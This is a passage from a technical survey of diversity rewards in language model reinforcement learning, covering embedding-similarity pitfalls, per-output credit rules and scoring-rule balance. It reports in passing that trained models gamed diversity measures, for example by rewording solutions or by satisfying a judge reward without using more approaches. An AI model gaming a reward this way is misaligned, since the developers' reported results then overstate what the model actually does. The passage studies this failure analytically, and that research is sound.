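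An increase in text length can mislead in the same way. On Super User, a technical question-and-answer site, answers grew from 103 to 109 words on average after ChatGPT's release, and their similarity under DeBERTa jumped by 1.62 standard deviations, compared with 1.90 in the site's placebo data.

This happens because a few directions dominate the embedding space. The mean similarity is an exact sum of contributions from perpendicular directions, and with DeBERTa the first direction accounts for 99.9% of it. All the vectors point nearly the same way, and those of longer comments are even more closely aligned. At 150 words the average similarity is 0.968, only 0.032 below that of two identical comments. Cutting the comments to ten words changes the similarity by twice that amount. A dominant direction does not always cause this problem. With mpnet the first direction accounts for 94% of the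 mean, but the link with length is in weaker directions.

Like DeBERTa, feature maps built from a language model's own activations are not trained to compare texts. This may partly explain why Jelassi and colleagues found whitening, which evens out the variance across directions, so important.

The size of the effect depends on the texts as well as the encoder. On answers from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Super User, similarity hardly changed with length under BGE, but under mpnet it fell as texts grew to about 40 words. So a developer has to test the chosen encoder on the model's own outputs, which takes little more than cutting them to several lengths and embedding them again.

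### Different wording, same approach

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether similarity measures detect different ways of solving a mathematics problem. Seventeen annotators compared 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems, with two annotators for each pair. Solutions counted as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the human judgments are less reliable in those areas.

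Cosine distance often contradicted these labels, for two reasons. First, correct solutions to a problem share a lot of material whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, setup steps and the answer format. Cosine distance was much worse at separating approaches on problems where solutions had more vocabulary in common. Second, paraphrasing a solution can change its distance from others a lot. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Even these local changes pushed solutions with the same approach farther apart than original solutions with different approaches.

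For a larger test, they had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by approach, then checked whether each measure gave a higher score to whichever of two sets contained more approaches. With four solutions per set, cosine distance was good at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. Four other encoders, two of them specialised for code, showed the same drop, as did measures based on word overlap and on the share of distinct equations.

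Lee and colleagues also trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with several diversity rewards. DQO is the determinant-based reward from Chen and colleagues. DIVER gives a bonus to correct solutions that differ from the rest of the set. One version measures this by how few word sequences a solution shares with the others, and another by whether it contains equations that no other solution has. GPT-5.2 sorted the solutions by approach, and the table shows the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

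| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, word sequences | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

DQO and the equation bonus recovered a little of the variety that GRPO had removed in the smaller model, but in the larger model all three diversity rewards left fewer approaches than GRPO alone. The determinant penalises near-duplicates heavily, but not reworded copies whose embeddings are far apart. DIVER's word-sequence measure rose during training, but 80.6% of the increase came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach. These were short runs on small models, so the effect may differ at larger scale.

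The lost approaches were useful. Lee and colleagues applied selection methods such as majority voting to candidate sets of equal size, and the sets that covered more approaches led to more correct answers.

### Counting claims and ideas

Cosine similarity is also poor at detecting contradictions. Wright and colleagues found that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94 under MiniLM. Replacing "information" with "quantum" gives 0.81, although this makes the claim false. Their method treats two claims as the same only if each implies the other.

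Several of the main study's findings disappeared when diversity was measured by the mean pairwise similarity of the responses. The similarity scores showed no effect of model size, little change over time, and no gain in diversity from giving a model web pages to consult. They still showed the largest contrasts, in which web search was more varied than the models and GPT-5 was more varied than GPT-4o. But the average similarity fell by only 0.2 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, while the effective number of claims rose more than fivefold. Length probably explains part of the loss, because responses could run to 2,100 tokens and each was represented by a single vector.

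Embeddings can also exaggerate a difference. Deng and colleagues collected ten product ideas from each of 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions, and a language model labelled every idea by fitness area, psychological need and type of product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of labels and GPT-4o's covered 89. Embedding measures ranked the groups in the experiment in the same order as the labels did, but they made the gap between people and GPT-4o, measured in standard deviations, two to three times as large, probably because people word their ideas in more varied ways. The labels are coarse and miss finer differences between products, but the result suggests that the human baselines in the first section, which also rely on embeddings, may overstate how much more varied people's ideas are.

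Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. The rewordings by Schaeffer and colleagues that did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas still made the embeddings more varied. When they told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions among one model's embeddings rose by 66%, from 17.4 to 28.9. This is weak evidence that the extra variety contained no new ideas, because the language model that labelled the ideas could not classify about 40% of the answers to the most effective rewordings, up from 20% with the original prompt.

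### Remedies and how well they work

Comparing texts of similar length works well. Liu and Shu sorted the Reddit comments into five length bands and averaged the similarity within each band. This reduced the false difference between the political groups from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09 with DeBERTa, and to below 0.5 with both sentence encoders. None of the remaining differences was significant. A batch of eight outputs is too small to divide into length bands. A program can instead cut all the outputs to the same length before embedding them, but the embeddings then leave out the ends of the longer ones.

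Centering, a common correction, is less reliable. It subtracts the average vector from every embedding and scales the results back to length 1. Under DeBERTa, similarity still depended on text length after centering, with the shortened comments averaging 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150. Centering also reversed a genuine effect from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which stories by writers who had received an idea from a language model were more alike than stories by unaided writers. All three encoders showed this effect before centering and the opposite afterwards. The assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and scaling these up magnified noise.

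Comparing several encoders exposed the length problem, because mpnet and DeBERTa gave very different results. The comparison did not help in mathematics, where all five encoders had the same weakness. Agreement among encoders trained for the same purpose is therefore only weak evidence that they measure similarity correctly.

Sorting outputs by meaning matches human judgment most closely. The GPT-5.2 judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the mathematics pairs and contradicted only 2 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators agreed. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge led to the same conclusions. Sorting up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems cost about $7 per trained model. But when Lee and colleagues used a judge as the training reward, the model learned to score well with that judge without using more approaches.

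Smaller classifiers need less compute but make more mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one, trained on human labels, that would rank an equivalent pair of answers above a distinct pair 81% of the time. Wright and colleagues used a sentence encoder to find each claim's six nearest neighbours, then a small network to test whether the claim and each neighbour imply each other. A judge rated the coherence of the resulting groups at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for groups based on embeddings alone. However, the judge also found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in an existing group, compared with 0.4% for the embedding method. Testing for implication therefore tends to overcount distinct claims, while grouping by embeddings tends to undercount them.

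### What training does with the errors

A similarity measure can match human judgments fairly well on ordinary outputs and still fail as a reward. In ordinary outputs, new ideas tend to come with new words, so different wording is a useful sign of different ideas. It stops being a reliable sign when a model is trained on the measure, because training rewards new wording even when the idea is the same.

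Suppose a model can lower a correct solution's average similarity to the rest of the set by 0.05, either by rewording it or by solving the problem another way. Rewording doesn't affect the chance of a correct answer, so with λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward rises by 0.05. If the new approach is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, its expected reward falls by a net 0.05. The policy gradient then makes rewording more common and the new approach rarer.

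The same thing can happen with length. GRPO subtracts the set's average reward, so similarity that all the outputs share equally cancels out, but an error that varies between outputs does not. Suppose three 150-word answers and one 10-word answer are equally good and no more alike in content than the Reddit comments. If DeBERTa's common direction accounts for all of their similarity, the short answer's average similarity to the others is about 0.936, and each long answer's is about 0.957. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small gap into an advantage of about +1.7 for the short answer and −0.6 for each long one, however small λ is. Training then makes short answers more common, even though they add no variety in content.

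## Turning batch similarity into a reward for each output

A policy gradient needs a reward for each output, but the mean similarity, the determinant and the Vendi score describe a whole batch. Giving every output in the batch the same penalty has no effect in GRPO because the shared penalty cancels out, so the program has to compute how much each output contributes to the batch's similarity.

### Where the factor 2 comes from

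Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to output y for some prompt, and k(y, y′) the similarity of two outputs. If the model samples two outputs independently, their expected similarity is

J = Σ p(y) p(y′) k(y, y′)

with the sum running over all pairs of possible outputs. This is also the expected mean pairwise similarity of a batch of any size. The model's distribution appears twice in J, so the product rule gives the gradient two terms, one for the change in p(y) and one for the change in p(y′). The two terms are equal because k is symmetric:

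∇J = 2 Σ ∇p(y) s(y), where s(y) = Σ p(y′) k(y, y′)

Here s(y) is the average similarity of y to a fresh output from the same model. Since ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), the gradient is also an expectation over the model's own samples:

∇J = 2 E[s(y) ∇log p(y)]

A policy gradient with reward r(y) moves the model along E[r(y) ∇log p(y)]. To lower J, the program should therefore give each output a reward of −2s(y). Jelassi and colleagues include this factor of 2 in their penalty. It arises because J compares two samples from the same model. When the model produces fewer river metaphors, both samples become less likely to be one, and each of these changes lowers the expected similarity.

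Programs can leave out the 2, as the basic form Q − λS does, but this changes the meaning of the weight, because a per-output penalty with weight c optimises a set-level penalty with weight c/2. Suppose a model chooses only between a river metaphor of quality 0.9 and a thief metaphor of quality 0.8, and that similarity is 0.9 between two metaphors of the same kind and 0.7 between different kinds. With λ = 1 in the basic form, the two kinds have equal rewards when the river's probability is 0.75, and training settles there. Maximising expected quality minus J directly, which is a set-level weight of 1, gives a probability of 0.625. The value 0.75 is the optimum for a set-level weight of 0.5. A developer who copies a weight from a paper therefore has to check which form it belongs to.

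### Estimating the penalty from a batch

The program can't average over every possible output, so it estimates s(y) by averaging y's similarity to the other n − 1 outputs in the batch. Those outputs are independent samples from the same distribution, so the estimate is unbiased. For the earlier four-output batch, where A, B and C are near-paraphrases and D is off topic, the estimates are 0.683 for A, 0.707 for B, 0.657 for C and 0.200 for D. B has the largest penalty because it is the closest to both other paraphrases.

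An easy mistake is to average over whole rows of the similarity matrix, including the 1 on the diagonal. This raises every estimate and multiplies the differences between outputs by (n − 1)/n. In the example, the gap between A and D falls from 0.483 to 0.363.

### Why the usual baseline is biased

Policy gradients are noisy, so programs normally subtract a baseline from each reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the output it applies to. Because probabilities sum to 1, ∇log p(y) averages to zero, and so does its product with any baseline that is independent of y.

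The usual leave-one-out baseline for an output A is the average reward of the other outputs. This baseline is independent of A when the reward measures only quality, but not when it includes a similarity penalty, because every other output's penalty includes its similarity to A. Each of these similarities has a weight of 1/(n − 1) in the other output's penalty, so together they add S/(n − 1) to the average penalty of the other outputs, where S is A's own penalty. Subtracting the baseline therefore cancels part of A's penalty, which it should leave intact.

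Jelassi and colleagues fix this by removing the output from the others' penalties before averaging them. Each of the other outputs is then compared with only n − 2 outputs, so the method needs at least three samples. For a penalty on the mean similarity, the corrected baseline is the mean pairwise similarity of the rest of the batch. Without A, the three remaining pairs have similarities of 0.92, 0.25 and 0.15, which average 0.44. A's penalty is 0.243 higher than this, so its corrected reward is −0.243. The corrected rewards for B, C and D are −0.290, −0.190 and +0.723.

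The uncorrected baseline gives −0.162, −0.193, −0.127 and +0.482, each exactly two thirds of the corrected value. The ratio is always (n − 2)/(n − 1), whatever the similarities are. The bias therefore weakens the penalty but doesn't change which outputs it favours.

The bias still matters when the penalty has to balance another reward, because it weakens only the penalty. With four outputs per prompt, the number Jelassi and colleagues used, a λ of 0.75 acts like 0.5. With 16 outputs, the penalty is only 7% weaker. With two outputs, the penalty disappears, since both have the same similarity to each other. GRPO's group average weakens the penalty relative to the quality reward by the same ratio. For the mean similarity, a developer can correct the bias by either using the corrected baseline or multiplying λ by (n − 1)/(n − 2).

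### Removing one output at a time

The mean similarity is easy to divide among outputs because similarity is symmetric. The Vendi score is harder to divide because it is computed from the eigenvalues of the whole similarity matrix. A general solution is to credit each output with the amount the set's score drops when that output is removed. Removing D lowers the example's Vendi score from 2.05 to 1.26, so D's credit is about 0.79. Removing B raises the score to 2.12, so B's credit is slightly negative. The plain determinant is less convenient for this because adding an output can never raise it, so no output could have a positive credit.

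Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, build their method on such leave-one-out credits. The steps are:

1. Compute each output's average similarity m to the others.
2. Convert it to −log(1 + m), so that a given increase in similarity costs more for a distinctive output than for one that already has many near neighbours.
3. Average these values to get the score of the set.
4. Remove one output, recompute everything for the rest, and take the full set's score minus the reduced set's score as the credit.

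The reduced set must still contain a pair, so this method also needs at least three outputs. The credits in the example are −0.078, −0.095, −0.060 and +0.218.

Li and colleagues' set-level score produces credits very similar to those from the earlier pairwise-separation methods they contrast it with. If the second step used −m instead of the logarithm, the credit would be exactly 2/n times the corrected reward from the previous subsection. The logarithm changes little because its slope varies only by a factor of two over the whole range of m. Because of the factor 2/n, doubling the number of outputs per prompt roughly halves the credits, so a weight tuned with 6 outputs is too weak with 12.

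The method adds λ times the credit to each advantage after GRPO has normalised the quality rewards. This avoids the problem in the previous section, where dividing by the standard deviation magnified a tiny penalty. If all four outputs in the example are correct and λ = 0.1, subtracting the penalty before normalising would give D an advantage of +1.73, while adding the credit afterwards gives it only +0.02. The weight λ therefore scales the credit equally for every prompt, including those where all the answers are right.

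The method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on six benchmarks from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%. Added to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, it raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With seven outputs per prompt during training, the model found at least two different correct solutions to 415 puzzles, up from 351, and the average number of different solutions on those puzzles rose from 2.3 to 3.5. These counts are better evidence of variety than an embedding score because a program can check the solutions. However, the baselines had no diversity term, so the results don't show that leave-one-out credit works better than a plain average similarity.

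### Averaging over many smaller sets

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, the marginal set advantage. The model samples N outputs for a prompt, and the program scores every possible set of n of them, with n smaller than N. It then subtracts the average score of all the sets from each set's score. An output's advantage is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it.

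With N = 4 and n = 2, the sets in the example are the six pairs of outputs. If a set's score is minus its similarity, the average score is −0.562. The three pairs containing D average −0.200, so D's advantage is +0.362. The advantages of A, B and C are −0.122, −0.145 and −0.095.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Ratio to the corrected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected baseline | −0.243 | −0.290 | −0.190 | +0.723 | 1 |
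| Usual leave-one-out baseline | −0.162 | −0.193 | −0.127 | +0.482 | 2/3 |
| Marginal set advantage, pairs | −0.122 | −0.145 | −0.095 | +0.362 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out credit with logarithm | −0.078 | −0.095 | −0.060 | +0.218 | about 0.3 |

All four rules thus give almost the same signal when the score is based on average similarity. The marginal set advantage has the benefit of setting the balance with quality correctly. If a set's score is its mean quality minus μ times its mean pairwise similarity, an output's advantage works out as

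(1/n − 1/N) × [quality difference − 2μ × similarity difference]

The quality difference is the output's quality minus the average quality of the others. The similarity difference is its average similarity to the others minus the corrected baseline. The factor of 2 and the correction both appear automatically, and the constant in front scales the whole update, as a change in the learning rate would. Orney and colleagues prove more generally that the expected update is proportional to the true gradient for any set score that doesn't depend on the order of the outputs.

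The choice of rule matters more for scores that don't break down into pairs. Orney and colleagues multiply a set's average correctness by its diversity. They measure diversity by having a language model sort the outputs by solution strategy, then dividing the number of different strategies in the set by n. Suppose A, B and C are correct and use one strategy, while D uses another and is wrong. With sets of three, the set without D scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, and each set with D scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. D's advantage is +0.028 and each correct answer's is −0.009, so training makes the wrong answer more common.

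Orney and colleagues intend this, since a promising strategy may fail several times before it works. They contrast their score with an ordinary bonus for answers that use rare strategies. In the same example, their version of that bonus is 1 for D and 0.11 for each of the others, so D is favoured only if the bonus is weighted above 1.125. But their own score can equally reward an off-topic answer if the judge counts it as a new strategy.

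They compared the two approaches and plain GRPO on mathematics, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and eight outputs per prompt. With GRPO, the average number of strategies among correct answers fell after about 200 steps. The bonus kept it roughly level, and Poly-EPO raised it steadily. The count alone is weak evidence, because the judge that counted the strategies also supplied the training signal. The share of test problems solved at least once in k attempts is stronger evidence. From about 32 attempts, the untrained model outperformed both GRPO and the bonus method, while Poly-EPO kept improving and gained up to 20%. But Poly-EPO both assigns credit differently from the bonus method and multiplies correctness by diversity, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

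### The argument for a shared signal

Orney and colleagues reject leave-one-out estimators because these give each output separate credit instead of a score shared across the set. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for keeping the score shared. In its method, the model samples several attempts at a problem, reads a set of them and writes a final answer. Only the final answer is scored for quality, and the attempts in the set share that reward.

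One attempt might set up the right equation but make an arithmetic slip, while another starts from the wrong equation but uses the technique needed to solve the problem. Both attempts are wrong, but combining them can lead to the right answer. Hamid and colleagues argue that removing outputs can't always show which one deserves credit, because the value may come from several outputs appearing together. The final answer is also a new text, so there is no selected attempt to reward.

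The objection is weaker for a similarity penalty, because similarity is measured between two outputs that contribute equally to it, so dividing it between them loses nothing. The marginal set advantage also gives each output its own number by averaging the shared signal over the sets that contain that output. If those sets have N − 1 members, each leaves out exactly one output, and the result is the ordinary leave-one-out credit minus its group average, divided by N − 1.

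Smaller sets do help when outputs are redundant. Suppose two of four attempts contain the key idea, and a set succeeds if it includes at least one of them. Removing any one attempt still leaves a successful set, so every leave-one-out credit is zero. Of the six possible pairs, only the pair in which neither attempt has the idea fails. The marginal set advantage is therefore +1/6 for each attempt with the idea and −1/6 for each attempt without it.

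Hamid and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with GRPO at an equal token budget. SPIRAL's accuracy was up to 15% higher when the models could combine their attempts. Part of that gain must come from practice at combining attempts, which GRPO didn't provide. When the attempts were independent and one correct answer was enough, SPIRAL was up to 11 times as efficient as GRPO as the number of attempts grew. When each model made a single, longer attempt, they performed about equally well. The reward had no diversity term, so these results suggest that a set-level quality reward can preserve some useful variety by itself when near-copies add little to the final answer.

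### Comparing outputs with an archive

A batch of eight outputs is only a small sample of what a model can produce, so some methods also compare each new output with an archive of earlier ones. The archived outputs are fixed, so the gradient for these comparisons has only one of the usual two terms, and the factor 2 disappears.

Averaging similarity over the whole archive penalizes near-copies less as the archive grows. Suppose the archive holds 10 outputs, and the model adds a novel output with an average similarity of 0.2 to them. If the model then produces a near-copy, the copy has a similarity of about 1 to the novel output and 0.2 to the rest, so its average is (10 × 0.2 + 1)/11 = 0.27. With 1,000 outputs in the archive, the average is only 0.2008, so the copy earns nearly the same novelty reward as the original. If a typical output has an average similarity of 0.5 to this larger archive,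 the model can repeat the novel output about 600 times before it scores no better than a typical one.

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this failure in a reward from automated safety testing, where one model writes varied test prompts for another. It shows that the scores of an output and its near-copy differ by at most about 2/(t + 1), where t is the size of the archive. With normalised embeddings, an output's average similarity to the archive is the dot product of its embedding and the archive's mean vector. In a large archive this mean hardly moves, so the reward keeps favouring the output whose embedding points furthest away from it, and the model repeats itself.

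Zhao and colleagues instead average over only the 16 nearest neighbours in the archive. Each near-copy takes one of the 16 places, so after 16 copies the reward for another is close to its minimum, whatever the size of the archive.

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives only correct answers a bonus, equal to 1 minus the similarity to the single nearest neighbour, so even the first near-copy receives almost no bonus. It looks for that neighbour in the rest of the batch and in a separate archive for each prompt, and adds the bonus after GRPO's normalisation. On six mathematics benchmarks, the bonus alone raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%. The baseline was plain GRPO, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the archive from that of the comparison within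 the batch.

An archive that keeps every earlier output also has the disadvantage that the model earns no bonus for returning to a solution it found early and has since stopped using, because that solution still counts as familiar. A penalty within the batch does reward the return, because it depends only on the model's current outputs.

An output's average similarity to the rest of its batch can hide a duplicate, so a reward can combine the average with the output's maximum similarity to any other output in the batch. The novelty score in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) is a weighted mix of the two. Such a mix penalises exact repetition strongly while still taking account of the other outputs.

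## Weighing the penalty against a reference answer

In the basic form Q − λS, the developer has to choose λ. When the training data include answers that the model should imitate, the goal of matching them determines λ instead. Energy-based fine-tuning, a training method from Jelassi and colleagues, uses a loss that compares the model's outputs with reference answers in feature space. Expanding that loss gives an alignment term and a diversity penalty in a fixed ratio.

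### The feature-matching loss

From here on, p is the reference distribution for a prompt and q is the model's distribution, which the previous section called p. Let m_p be the mean embedding of the reference answers and m_q the mean embedding of the model's outputs. The feature-matching loss for the prompt is the squared distance between the two means:

L = |m_q − m_p|² = m_q·m_q − 2 m_q·m_p + m_p·m_p

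The full loss averages this over prompts. The dot product of two means equals the average dot product over all pairs, so each of the three parts is an average similarity. The first is J, the expected similarity of two model outputs. The second contains A, the expected similarity of a model output to a reference answer. The third is the similarity of two reference answers, which training can't change. Therefore

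L = J − 2A + constant

The reward for a single output weights the two terms equally. The gradient of J has a factor of 2, as shown in the previous section, and A already has a coefficient of 2, so the reward is twice the output's similarity to the reference answer minus twice its average similarity to the rest of the set. Apart from the overall factor of 2, this is Q − λS with λ = 1.

The metaphors about time show how the two terms interact. In the reference distribution, 70% of answers say "river" and 30% say "thief". Two metaphors of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0.7. A river metaphor's average similarity to the reference answers is then 0.84, and a thief metaphor's is 0.76. These values stay the same throughout training, but the penalty depends on what the model currently produces:

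| Model's share of rivers | Penalty, river | Penalty, thief | Net reward, river | Net reward, thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.72 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Training pushes the share of river metaphors, x, toward 70%, the exact point where the rewards balance. The loss is 0.4(x − 0.7)². Different similarity values would change the 0.4, but the minimum would stay at 70% as long as metaphors of the same kind are more alike than metaphors of different kinds.

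### Learning from one reference answer at a time

Most datasets have only one reference answer per prompt, which isn't enough to compute m_p. Jelassi and colleagues use the embedding of that one answer instead. On average, this raises the loss by the variance of the reference embeddings. The variance doesn't depend on the model, so the expected gradient stays the same.

The measured loss therefore can't reach zero, even for a perfect model. In the metaphor example, its minimum is 0.184. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that if the texts come from random positions in long documents, the minimum never falls as the completions get longer. So a reported value is informative only when compared with another model's value on the same data and at the same completion length.

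If a prompt appears in the data with a single reference answer and the model trains on it many times, the best policy for that prompt is to repeat the answer. The model can learn variety only from prompts that have several answers, or from similar prompts with different answers. The same is true of training with cross-entropy.

The loss also targets no more variety than the reference answers contain. If other language models wrote those answers, as they did for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, even a perfectly weighted penalty would reproduce their limited variety.

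### Changing the weight

Some developers may prefer outputs closer to the reference answers, even if those outputs vary less. To allow this, Jelassi and colleagues multiply the diversity term by a factor α between 0 and 1, so that training minimises αJ − 2A. This moves the target from m_p to m_p/α. They note that the loss is no longer a proper scoring rule when α differs from 1, and they tested only 0, 0.5 and 1. The calculation below is not in their paper, and it also covers values above 1, which a developer who wants more variety might try.

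The effect is easiest to calculate with features that register only identical answers. Every answer then has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to all others. Let there be four possible answers, a river metaphor, a thief metaphor and two nonsense strings, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The optimal model for each α is:

| α | River | Thief | Nonsense 1 | Nonsense 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
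| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

To derive these values, note that the reward for answer y is 2p(y) − 2αq(y). At the optimum, all the answers the model still gives must earn the same reward, since otherwise moving probability to a better-paid answer would lower the loss. So p(y) − αq(y) equals some constant c. Adding this up over K possible answers gives 1 − α = Kc, and solving for q gives

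q(y) = p(y)/α + (1 − 1/α)/K

When α is above 1, both parts are positive or zero, so the formula holds for every answer. When α is below 1, the second part is negative and the formula can give some answers a negative probability. Those answers get a probability of zero, and the calculation is repeated with K equal to the number of remaining answers. For α = 0.5, two answers remain, and the formula subtracts 0.5 from 1.4 and from 0.6.

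An underweighted penalty therefore removes the rarest answers first. The thief metaphor disappears once α is 0.4 or less. With reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the rarest answer has zero probability at α = 0.8, while the most common one has risen only from 0.5 to 0.56. A value of α slightly below 1 can eliminate unusual answers even when its effect on the average similarity score looks harmless.

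When the penalty is overweighted, the formula describes a model that draws from the reference distribution with probability 1/α and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the K possible answers. At α = 2, half of its outputs come from the random choice. The probability of the thief metaphor, the less common good answer, falls from 0.3 to 0.275, so the extra variety consists entirely of nonsense. With real text, K is the number of possible strings, almost all of which are gibberish, so even α = 1.1 would make about 9% of the optimal model's outputs gibberish.

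The problem remains with a more realistic encoder. Suppose the reference answers have an average similarity of 0.7 to each other, and off-topic texts have a similarity of 0.1 to everything, including each other. If the model keeps the reference proportions among its on-topic answers and goes off topic with probability ε, the loss is lowest at ε = 1 − 1/α. At α = 2, this again means that half of the model's outputs are off topic.

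In practice, training may never reach this optimum. A policy gradient learns only from outputs the model samples, and a pretrained model hardly ever produces random strings. Off-topic but fluent sentences are a more realistic form of noise. A KL penalty would also keep the model closer to its starting distribution. Jelassi and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(−χ·φ(y)), where φ(y) is the answer's embedding and χ is a vector of limited length. If all embeddings have length 1, this can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(2|χ|), so a string that was extremely unlikely at the start stays unlikely unless χ is long. With α = 1, χ is the vector within the length limit that makes the reference answers most probable. As α approaches 0, the optimum favours answers whose embeddings are similar to the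 mean reference embedding. Jelassi and colleagues used the KL penalty only in this analysis, not in their experiments.

### The same balance in other losses

Statisticians arrived at the same balance when looking for ways to score probability forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) distinguishes proper scoring rules, where a wrong forecast can tie with the true distribution, from strictly proper ones, where every wrong forecast does worse. As *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, some authors define the best score as the highest and others as the lowest, so the signs of the two terms differ between papers.

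The case with features that register only identical answers is a classic strictly proper rule, the Brier score from 1950. With higher values better, it is

2q(y) − Σ q(x)²

where y is the observed answer and the sum runs over all possible answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, use it to evaluate models whose probabilities they can't compute. They point out that the sum is the probability that two independent outputs are identical, so two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate. The program gives one point for each output that matches the reference answer and subtracts one point if the outputs match each other.

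When the reference answer is "river", two outputs of "river" score 2 − 1 = 1 point. One "river" and one "thief" also score 1 point, so the second "river" adds nothing. Over many reference answers, a model that outputs "river" 70% of the time, which is the correct distribution, averages 0.58. An even split averages 0.50, and always outputting "river" averages 0.40. Without the subtraction, always outputting "river" would score highest, with 1.40 against 1.16 for the correct distribution.

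The *energy score* replaces exact matches with distances:

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent model outputs, represented as vectors, and y is the reference. Lower values are better. The second term, like J, compares two model outputs, so its gradient has a factor of 2, which the weight of one half cancels. Each output's reward is therefore its average distance to the rest of the set minus its distance to the reference, with equal weights.

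De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules*, multiply the second term by a factor equivalent to α and calculate the result when both the data and the model are normally distributed. The optimal mean is always correct, but the spread is too small when α is below 1. For the score above, the model's variance is the true variance divided by (2/α² − 1), which is 68% of the true variance at α = 0.9 and 14% at α = 0.5. They consider no values above 1, but the same calculation gives 2.6 times the true variance at α = 1.2. From about α = 1.41 there is no optimum, because a wider distribution always scores better. Overweighting is therefore even more damaging here than with a finite list of answers, where the worst outcome is a uniform distribution.

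The feature-matching loss also belongs to a family called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. For any suitable similarity function k, the squared MMD between the model and the reference is

E[k(X, X′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

where Y and Y′ are independent reference answers. If k is the dot product of two embeddings, this is exactly the feature-matching loss. *Reverse Markov Learning* (2025) notes that the distance associated with the energy score is a variant of MMD as well. The coefficients 1, −2 and 1 are those of a squared difference, which is why none of these losses has a free diversity weight.

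The same balance appears in image generation. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a generator by moving each generated image towards real images and away from other generated ones. Swapping the real and generated distributions reverses the movement, so when the two are equal, the movement must equal its own opposite and is therefore zero. If the repulsion were doubled, a generator that already matched the data would start to move away from it.

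### Changing the weight by accident

A program can set α to 1 and still train with a different effective weight, for example if it includes each output's similarity to itself in the average, as described in the previous section. With four outputs, this mistake lowers the effective α to 0.75, and in the example with identical-answer features it raises the optimal share of rivers from 70% to about 77%. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* that the corresponding mistake in the energy score, dividing by n² instead of n(n − 1) for n simulated runs, makes the result depend on n.

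GRPO's group average also weakens the penalty and causes a larger error. With four outputs, the effective α is 2/3 and the optimal share of rivers is 80%. With 16 outputs, the share is 71%, which is close to correct.

Zhou and colleagues also analyse three scoring methods that lack the balance. They study traffic simulators that produce a different trajectory on each run, but their results on squared error apply to any model with random outputs. The first method averages the squared errors of the individual runs. This average is the sum of the error in the mean, the model's spread and the data's spread, so a model can improve its score by removing its own spread, as it can when α = 0. The second method averages the trajectories, then computes one error, which contains no information about spread.

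The third method scores only the run closest to the observation, which allows variety because the other runs can differ without affecting the score. Zhou and colleagues show that the best distribution then depends on the number of runs. The same is true when a set of language model outputs is rewarded if at least one matches the reference. If "river" and "thief" are the only possible answers, the optimal share of rivers is 70% for sets of two, 57% for sets of four and 53% for sets of eight. The share for sets of two matches the reference distribution only by coincidence, and larger sets push the model away from that distribution, towards an even split.

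### When equal means imply equal distributions

Even with the correct weight, the feature-matching loss compares only mean embeddings. Jelassi and colleagues state that the loss is strictly proper if the features are rich enough that equal means imply equal distributions. They suggest that their features, which have thousands of dimensions, come close to meeting this condition.

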